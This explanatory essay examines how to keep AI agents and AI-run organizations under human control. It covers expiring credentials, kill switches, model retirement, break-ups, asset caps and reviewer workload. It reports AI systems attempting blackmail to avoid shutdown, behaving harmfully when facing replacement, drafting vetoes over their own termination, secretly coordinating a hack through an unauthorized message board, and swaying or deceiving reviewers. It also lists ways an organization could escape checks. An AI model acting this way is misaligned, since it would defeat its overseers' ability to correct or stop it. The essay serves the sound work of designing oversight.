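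Most agents need permission to do anything outside their own program. A service such as an email provider typically issues an access token, a piece of data that the agent sends with each request. Tokens under OAuth 2.0, the usual standard, last 15 to 60 minutes, according to *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026).

An agent's permission can last much longer than any one of its access tokens. A user who lets an agent into her mailbox to sort last month's receipts often grants access until she withdraws it, and the agent's software keeps collecting new tokens in the meantime. A ten-minute task may leave a permission active for a year because nobody remembers it. Automatic renewal of web certificates creates the same problem.

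Agents that start other agents are harder to control. Deochake, an engineer at the security company SentinelOne, gives the example of a coding agent that starts 50 sub-agents to repair a company's software. The main agent goes wrong and its operator shuts it down, but the sub-agents keep changing the code, using access tokens that stay valid for up to an hour. He calls these sub-agents zombie agents.

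His proposal makes a sub-agent's access depend on a regular signal from its parent, much like Sterritt's stay-alive signal. It works as follows:

1. The parent creates a digital key for each sub-agent and, every 10 seconds, sends out a short signed message stamped with the time.
2. When a sub-agent asks a service for something, it must include a recent message from its parent along with its own signature.
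3. The service checks both signatures and compares the time stamp with its own clock. If the message is too old, it refuses.

Nobody has to tell the service that the parent has stopped. The messages cease, the last one goes stale, and the sub-agents lose access. If the parent has sub-agents that started their own sub-agents, those lose access too. Deochake gives the longest time that a sub-agent can keep its access after the parent stops as

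*W* ≤ *W*max + Δ*h* + ε

where *W*max is the oldest message a service will accept, Δ*h* is the interval between messages and ε allows for clocks that disagree slightly. With his recommended settings, the limit is about 40 seconds, a ninetieth of an hour. If each of the 50 sub-agents makes a change every five seconds, they could make 400 changes in that time, compared with 36,000 in an hour.

Deochake tested the system with agents that ran on a small OpenAI model. In one trial, 49 agents on four levels all lost access within the predicted time. In another, he used malicious instructions to get past the agents' other safeguards, and the agents still could not use their tools once the parent had lost its authority. The checks added less than 1 percent to the time the agents' actions took. No one else has reported results. A full deployment would require the services that agents use to adopt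 the checks.

He also acknowledges limits to the design. It cannot tell that an agent is misbehaving, so a person or a monitoring program must notice and stop the parent. Someone who stole the parent's signing key could keep sending messages. As with Sterritt's signal, a network failure would cut off agents that were working properly. A parent that is itself an AI agent could also keep sending messages without anyone deciding that it should.

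Other proposals put a person's approval closer to each action. *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026) would store the user's real credentials on a server that the agent cannot open. The agent would receive a token for a specific operation on a specific resource, such as reading one file until a set time, and the server would carry out the request and return the result. An agent could pass authority to another agent, but never more than it had. If the user canceled the original permission, all permissions derived from it would end too.

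Sweeney's server must be working whenever an agent acts, and it is an obvious target for thieves because it holds everybody's credentials. Deochake's services can check a message without contacting anyone, but they would keep accepting a healthy parent's sub-agents until somebody stopped the parent.

| Kind of permission | How long a sub-agent keeps access after its parent stops | Status in late 2026 |
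|---|---|---|
| Ordinary access token | Up to 15–60 minutes | In wide use |
| Short-lived certificate | Up to 5–15 minutes | In use |
| Parent's signal (Deochake) | About 40 seconds | Prototype tested by its author |
| Delegation server (Sweeney) | Until the user cancels or the token expires | Draft |

Sweeney's document is an internet draft, a proposal that anybody can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. No working group has adopted it, and it will lapse on 29 January 2027 unless its author updates it, because internet drafts expire after six months. Sweeney counts several dozen individual drafts on agents' identity or permissions. In June 2026 the IETF group responsible for OAuth formally added agents acting for users to its work, and a related group was discussing whether to adopt a general framework for agents. The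 drafts differ on whether agents should hold long-lasting credentials at all. One would let agents use such credentials to keep working while the user is offline.

The Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group, is at an earlier stage, with a pre-draft whose abstract is still a placeholder. In that document, *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, Bucci and Lu propose that every grant of authority to an automated system should be limited by time or circumstance, and that a system should refuse to act whenever it can't confirm that it has permission, even during a network failure. They also note that someone may cancel a permission while an agent is using it, so the rules must settle in advance whether the action goes through.

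These checks all work by controlling access. A sub-agent that loses its permissions may keep running on its computer, and it can still use anything that doesn't require them.

### Bills that would require an off switch

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, but the bill did not become law. It covered very large AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed the ability to promptly halt the training and every copy of the model under its control. The developer would also have had to consider whether a sudden shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

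Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that it singled out models for their size and cost, whether or not anybody used them in risky settings, and might give the public false confidence. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but does not require an off switch.

The European Union's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. Gardhouse and colleagues say many agents would fall outside the high-risk category, because the act classifies a system mainly by its intended use. An agent that only orders stock for a café would probably not be covered, but one that also hires the baristas might be,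 since the act lists recruitment as a high-risk use.

The act also assumes that a system has clear limits when it goes into use and that particular people are responsible for it. An agent that changes its methods, finds new tools and starts other agents does not fit those assumptions well. It is unclear, for example, whether a requirement to stop "the system" covers its sub-agents, a gap that matters in light of Deochake's zombie agents.

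SB 1047 would have covered only copies of a model that the developer controlled. If an agent runs on a copy that its user has downloaded, the developer cannot switch it off.

### How companies retire AI models

Developers already end AI models on a schedule. Keeping an old model available takes computing power that a newer one could use, so they have a commercial reason to retire old models. Anthropic, for example, publishes a date before which it will not retire each current model and promises at least 60 days' notice. Requests to a retired model fail, so any product that still relies on it stops working. The published date guarantees customers a minimum life for the model, but Anthropic alone decides when to retire it.

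When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT with little warning. Many users objected, some because they relied on GPT-4o for their work and others because they had grown attached to its conversational style. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days and promised plenty of notice before any later removal.

The reprieve lasted six months. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it kept to the date despite new protests. It said only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. That figure somewhat understates demand, because only paying users could choose GPT-4o and it was no longer the default. Its remaining defenders were a small group with strong feelings, the kind Olson expected to win, but they could only complain and cancel their subscriptions. They had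 no vote on the decision, and OpenAI had a commercial reason to go ahead.

Anthropic has made the retirement of its AI models easier to reverse. In November 2025 it promised to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released, for at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with them and suitable computers can run the model again. Anthropic's reasons included users' attachment to particular models, old models' value for research, and tests in which some Claude models behaved harmfully when they faced replacement. It also said it would interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they expressed, without promising to act on them.

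Anthropic's promise to keep the weights of its retired models costs little, because storing weights is much cheaper than running a model for the public. Under the promise, retirement takes a model out of general use without deleting it. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying subscribers and to researchers who asked for it. The promise depends on the company's survival, and it does not oblige Anthropic to bring any model back.

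Retiring a model does not end an agent that used it. Luna ran on Claude Opus 4.8 when it recommended the dismissal and on Claude Fable 5 during another incident in July. The store, bank account, notes and name carried over from one model to the next.

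## Which checks would carry over to AI-run organizations

Luna's store carried on when the model behind it changed, so a check on the model alone would not end an AI-run organization.

The need for people also limited human institutions, without any legislation. People can quit, strike or refuse orders, as Blaise Compaoré found in Burkina Faso. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve human interests partly because they need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that this pressure will weaken as AI replaces them. An organization with no human staff has no one to go on strike, so it would need stronger formal checks.

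The table applies the five questions to each device.

| Device | What triggers it | Who decides | What they need to know | What happens afterward | How the organization could escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End date on permissions | A date that banks and other services check | A named person who must renew | What the agents did and what work remains | A person takes over accounts and contracts | Money moved out before the date |
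| Term limit on the model | A date or a number of tasks | The owner, who picks the next model | Whether the new model behaves differently | The next model receives the files | A successor with the same files and instructions |
| Break-up | A court ruling | A judge | Whether the parts share a model or a channel | Each part gets its own owner and accounts | Coordination between the parts |
| Limit on assets | A balance above the limit | Nobody, if the bank enforces it | Every account the organization holds | The surplus goes to the owner | Cryptocurrency or a foreign account |
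| Required human owner | The owner's death or resignation | A company registry | Who really controls the company | A new owner steps in or the company closes | A paid stand-in or a laxer country |

### End dates on things that cannot be copied

Programs are easy to copy, so deleting one copy may not end anything. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib point out in *How to Count AIs* (2026) that AI agents can also split, merge and vanish, which makes them hard to count. An organization can't copy its bank balance or its lease, and someone outside it has a say over each. An end date on an account or a lease works as it does on a web certificate, because another party checks the date.

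Suppose an agent with a payment card that expires on 30 June has copied itself onto ten other computers. On 1 July the card company declines purchases from the original and all ten copies, even if nobody knows where they are. The expiry would not recover any money they had already moved, so the card also needs a spending limit.

Arbel and colleagues would build a similar control into company law. They propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. Each of its legal acts, such as signing a contract or selling property, would need a digital certificate, and the law would ignore any act without one. The certificates are mainly meant to let courts trace each act to the human owners. But if the certificate had an end date, the company could make no new contracts after it, however many copies of the software were still running.

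An end date on the main permission does little if lesser permissions remain valid after it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a legal "kill switch", agreed to by contract, that expiry can trigger. As in Sweeney's proposal, canceling one credential would also cancel every credential derived from it. The switch would take effect only after any notice period in the contract, and this delay would protect customers but give a misbehaving agent more time.

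A fixed date can also come too late if an agent's powers grow before then. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that is approved to read a calendar and later gains access to email, files or payments without any change to its code. The paper recommends new approval whenever an agent gets a new tool or starts delegating to sub-agents. It also favors giving agents short-lived, narrow permissions but a stable identity record, so that investigators could trace an agent after its permissions had lapsed.

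*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) draws on aviation, where a standard for software tools lists the changes that require a tool to be qualified again. It argues that every document approving the use of an AI system should state a date on which it lapses, the events that would end it sooner, and who must start the new review. It found no current AI governance instrument that does all this, so in practice approvals remain valid by default.

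Emergencies call for an off switch. *Why AI Needs Brakes Before It Can Go Faster* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a bill from a Democrat and a Republican in the US House that would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep a way to slow or stop them, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action. Unlike an end date, the switch would work only if someone noticed the danger and decided to act.

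### Term limits and break-ups

Replacing a model may change an organization much less than replacing a president, who brings new advisers, ambitions and enemies. The new model starts work by reading its predecessor's files and following the same instructions. If the same company developed both models, they may also share faults from training. The organization may therefore behave much as before, as Mexico's ruling party did under successive presidents.

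An owner could make replacing the AI model a more effective check by switching developers, rewriting the instructions and passing on only the files the new model needs. State legislatures with term limits lost knowledge that they could not easily replace. An AI-run organization could lose less, because it could keep its customer records while discarding the previous model's plans. A rival developer would also have a commercial reason to report what the previous model did wrong, much as politicians who hope to succeed a president have a reason to defend the presidential term limit.

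But models from different developers may have more in common than rival politicians do. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", an unstable and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Other companies' models fell into the same behavior after a few lines of prompting, perhaps because they had learned it from the publicity about Sydney.

Term limits may be more useful for the people who supervise an AI-run organization, much as Texas limits the terms of its sunset commission's members. An agent that talks to the same reviewer every month could learn which arguments persuade her, and that knowledge would be useless with a new reviewer.

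A break-up raises a similar problem if the new companies share a model. Suppose a court splits an AI-run retailer into two companies with separate owners, but both keep the same model and pricing instructions. If the two agents see the same costs and demand, they will probably set similar prices without communicating. American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on prices but generally does not punish them for arriving at the same price separately, so customers might gain nothing from the split.

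Agents can also find ways to communicate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes OpenAI agents that used an unauthorized shared message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of the software platform Hugging Face.

The Bell break-up gave the separated companies different interests, and Arbel and colleagues give a reason to expect something similar among AI-run companies. An AI system needs money and computing power to pursue any goal, so the AI managers of a company should guard its resources from agents that do not share their goals. But by the same reasoning, managers with the same goals would have reason to cooperate across companies. To create real competition, a court would have to order different models, separate instructions and monitored communications, as well as new owners.

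### Limits on money and a required owner

A cap on reserves could end an AI-run organization, but a 5 percent payout rule would not, just as it does not end a foundation. Suppose a company costs $10,000 a month to run and may hold no more than $60,000, with any surplus going to its owner. If its customers leave, it must close within six months unless someone chooses to put in more money. The cap would not stop a profitable fraud, and it would make a sound company more likely to fail in a bad year.

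Kulveit and colleagues suggest restricting AI systems' ownership of assets and participation in markets, taxing AI revenue, and requiring human oversight of critical decisions. They expect these measures to be mostly "stopgaps". The more income a restriction costs companies, the more reason they have to evade it. Countries that restrict AI could also lose ground to those that do not, unless they coordinate.

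Argentina may offer an early test of these checks. In June 2026 President Javier Milei announced a bill to create "non-human corporations". CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans* reports that such a company would still need a human administrator to oversee it. *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that a human promoter would face unlimited liability. The government said it wanted Argentina to be an "attractive jurisdiction" for automated companies, and Arbel told reporters that the country could gain a "huge competitive advantage". If it does, a neighbor could compete by dropping the requirement for a human administrator, as New Jersey once competed for corporations and Delaware for trusts.

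A required owner can also be an owner in name only. Suppose a man agrees to be the legal owner of 500 AI-run companies for $1,000 a year each. Each year he earns $500,000 and has about four working hours for each company. Unlimited liability would discourage this if he had savings to lose, but companies could hire people who had none. A limit on the number of companies one person may represent would work better, as long as registries shared their records.

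*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) considers what happens when nobody can find the owner of autonomous software. An automated newsletter could keep collecting subscriptions and paying its bills after the record of its ownership was lost. A service with no known owner might also avoid tax and undercut competitors that pay it. The economist Tyler Cowen has asked why anyone would own an AI if he could "renounce ownership, and enjoy its services tax-free". Fagan proposes that if the software runs on one person's own server, the law should treat that person as the owner. If it runs on a large cloud service, the first person to gain access and take custody could claim it, and the government could pay a bounty if the software itself was not worth claiming.

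Fagan's rules would give every AI system an owner who could be taxed and sued. But they would also reward people for breaking into systems that only appear to have no owner, and a new owner who profits from a system has no reason to ask whether it should keep running. The rules would work better if a new owner's claim to a system lapsed after a year unless the owner showed what the system did.

A country can apply its rules to any company that does business there, so that companies can't avoid them by registering elsewhere. For example, it could forbid banks and cloud services from serving an AI-run company that has no verified human owner. Browser makers have similar power over certificate authorities because they can stop trusting an authority's certificates. The ban would still miss an agent that ran on its owner's computer and used only cryptocurrency.

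### How much reviewing it would take

A commentary in Cyber Daily, an Australian security news outlet, recommends giving every AI agent that does real work in an organization an "authority lease", which expires unless a named human owner confirms it again. A company running 30,000 agents on 30-day leases would have to decide 1,000 renewals a day, or 7,000 a week. At 20 minutes each, that would take about 58 people working 40-hour weeks.

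Longer permissions need fewer reviewers, but unneeded permissions stay active longer. The last column assumes that an agent's work is equally likely to end at any point in the period and that the next review catches it.

| Length of permission | Renewals per day | Reviewers on duty each day | Average time an unneeded permission stays active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 4,286 | 179 | 3.5 days |
| 30 days | 1,000 | 42 | 15 days |
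| 90 days | 333 | 14 | 45 days |
| 365 days | 82 | 3 or 4 | 183 days |

A company that runs 30,000 agents can probably afford 58 reviewers. But if each agent started 50 sub-agents and each sub-agent needed its own review, the company would need more than 2,000 reviewers on duty. This is another reason to end sub-agents' permissions when their parent's permissions end, so that a person reviews only the parent.

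Twenty minutes is also a short time to review a month of an agent's work. An agent that takes 200 actions a day takes 6,000 in a month, so a reviewer would have to read five a second to check them all. Software reviewers already face pressure to hurry. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code.

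A company could review agents in groups. If 100 agents do the same job under the same instructions, one two-hour review could cover all of them, and ten such reviews a day would take fewer than three people. But the agents may not stay alike. If one gained access to payments, a reviewer who read only the group's description would miss it.

Sampling reviews agents individually but leaves most of them unexamined, and those continue by default. Two reviewers can check 50 of each day's 1,000 renewals. They have a 40 percent chance of finding at least one misbehaving agent if ten are due that day, but only a 5 percent chance if there is just one. An agent that renews monthly has a 54 percent chance of going a whole year without a check. Sampling can show how common a fault is, but it is a poor way to catch one dangerous agent.

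Another AI system could read all 1,000 records and pass on the doubtful ones. Suppose it flags nine of ten misbehaving agents and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. People would then have about 59 cases a day to check, which takes two or three reviewers, and would see far more of the real problems than in a random sample. These figures assume that the reviewing system's mistakes are unrelated to the agents' mistakes. If both use the same model, the reviewing system may approve the mistakes that model tends to make. Kulveit and colleagues warn that checking AI decisions may come to depend on "yet more AI-driven cognition". Using a model from another developer and giving people some unflagged cases to check would reduce this risk but not remove it.

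### Persuading the reviewer

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons why a reviewer who cannot read 6,000 records should not simply ask the agent to explain itself. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, although the debaters had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research.

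In another experiment, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional canvassers by 7 pence, compared with a conversation about something else.

The AI systems seem to have won mostly by saying more. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against the AI. Participants were poor at spotting falsehoods. Whether they felt their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

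Hackenburg and colleagues mention the risk that AI systems could sway the people who audit them, but they did not test it. Their participants answered surveys online and had no records to consult, so trained reviewers with records to consult might resist better. Prior knowledge helped only a little, as AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among less informed participants and 5.4 among better informed ones.

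A word limit on what an agent may submit would help, but even the restricted AI was as persuasive as a trained debater. It would be safer if the reviewer did not talk with the agent and worked from records the agent cannot edit. The effect on opinions faded from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later, but that would not help a reviewer who approved the renewal the same afternoon. A second approver who had never dealt with the agent would offer better protection.

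### Resistance and dependence

An agent pursuing a goal may treat its own end date as an obstacle. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down, in scenarios the researchers had arranged. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) studied rules that AI agents drafted in 40 sessions. In 35 sessions, the agents included clauses on consent to changes, and some of these clauses would require an agent's consent before anyone terminated it. This is weak evidence that the agents wanted to survive, because many of the clauses closely followed human rules on personal data and medical treatment. But it shows that an agent asked to draft its own charter might include a veto over its closure.

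An agent has less to gain from some kinds of resistance when its permission has an end date than when it has an off switch. It can survive an off switch by frightening one person into doing nothing. If its permission expires by default, it must instead get someone to approve a renewal, though it could still threaten or deceive the approver. If renewal requires two people, each with an independent 10 percent chance of giving in, the agent succeeds 1 percent of the time.

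A known expiry date may also tempt an agent to act while it can, as Gouverneur Morris feared of a president who could not be re-elected. The agent's permissions should therefore shrink as the date approaches, starting with the power to move money. Developers should avoid rewarding agents in training for getting renewed, since that would teach them whatever wins renewals, including flattery and concealment.

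The second objection is that people will come to depend on an AI-run organization and renew it whatever the review finds. This seems more likely than a struggle, because it needs no misbehavior. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to hand more decisions to AI under competitive pressure, and to stop training people for work that AI may soon do. After a few years, nobody may be left who could run the warehouse by hand. Parliament faced the same problem with the East India Company's rule in India.

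Some critics doubt the larger forecast. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that accounts like Kulveit and colleagues' assume uninterrupted AI progress as people lose influence. If weaker economies and governments slowed that progress, people would have more time to correct mistakes. But a single company or hospital can become dependent on an AI system without any general decline.

Owners can keep an alternative to the system available by practicing without it. A shop could switch off its agents for one day each quarter and have staff take orders on paper. It would lose some sales but learn whether it could survive a refusal to renew the agents. Without a tested alternative, the end date would add paperwork and the risk of an accidental outage like O2's, and reviewers would never dare to enforce it.

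### A one-year charter

The following charter for an AI-run company borrows from several of these devices. Nobody has tested it.

1. The charter lasts one year and names a human owner. It lists the models, tools and accounts the agents may use and caps the company's reserves.
2. The owner must seek new approval before adding a tool, changing the model or entering a new line of business.
3. Renewal requires the consent of the owner and of an outside examiner whom the registry assigns. An examiner may review the same company for at most three years. If either of them does not approve, the charter ends.
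4. The examiner works from bank statements, service logs, complaints and a list of every active permission, all of which come from outside the company where possible. The agents may submit one page and may not contact the examiner.
5. The owner must show that she can stop every agent, including sub-agents, and that the company has practiced working without them.
6. Nobody may sign a contract that runs past the end date unless the owner agrees to take it over.

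Requiring two approvals can shut down useful companies. If the owner and the examiner each have a 95 percent chance of approving a useful company, independently of each other, it has a 90 percent chance of passing each annual review and a 60 percent chance of lasting five years. Giving rejected companies a second hearing with a new examiner, where the owner also reconsiders, would raise the chance of lasting five years to 95 percent. It would also raise a bad company's chance of renewal from 9 percent to 17 percent, if each approver had a 30 percent chance of passing it.

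The charter needs a separate rule for incidents shortly before its deadline. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. Investigators would ask which safeguards were active, whether the agent deceived people and whether it colluded with other agents. The charter could allow one 60-day extension, during which the agents could complete existing orders but not take new ones. Without a limit on extensions, the charter could go from one short renewal to the next, as Section 702 did.

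A legislature could take the examiner's place for AI systems that governments use. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes banning certain government uses of AI unless Congress approves the particular system by law. The president would have to describe the system's safeguards, its authorized users and the changes he might make to it. If each approval also had an end date, the ban would return unless Congress renewed the approval. Supporters could still put the renewal in a must-pass bill.

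When a company's charter ends, its agents would immediately lose the power to spend or sign anything. A human liquidator named in the charter would have 90 days to deliver or refund orders, pay the staff and close the accounts. Every contract would state the end date, so suppliers and customers would know the risk. The owner would take over any lease and keep the records in case of lawsuits.

The company would need to set aside money for this. Three months of rent and wages at a store like Andon Market would cost about $42,000. That is more than two-thirds of the balance Luna had left in its fifth month, so a rule requiring that reserve would have forced Luna's owner to add money or close the store much earlier.

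The owner could also copy the agents' files and register a new company the next day, much as Nicholas Biddle obtained a Pennsylvania charter for a bank that had lost its federal one. The registry could treat an application from the same owner, or with the same files, as a request for renewal, but a registry in another country would not have to do the same.
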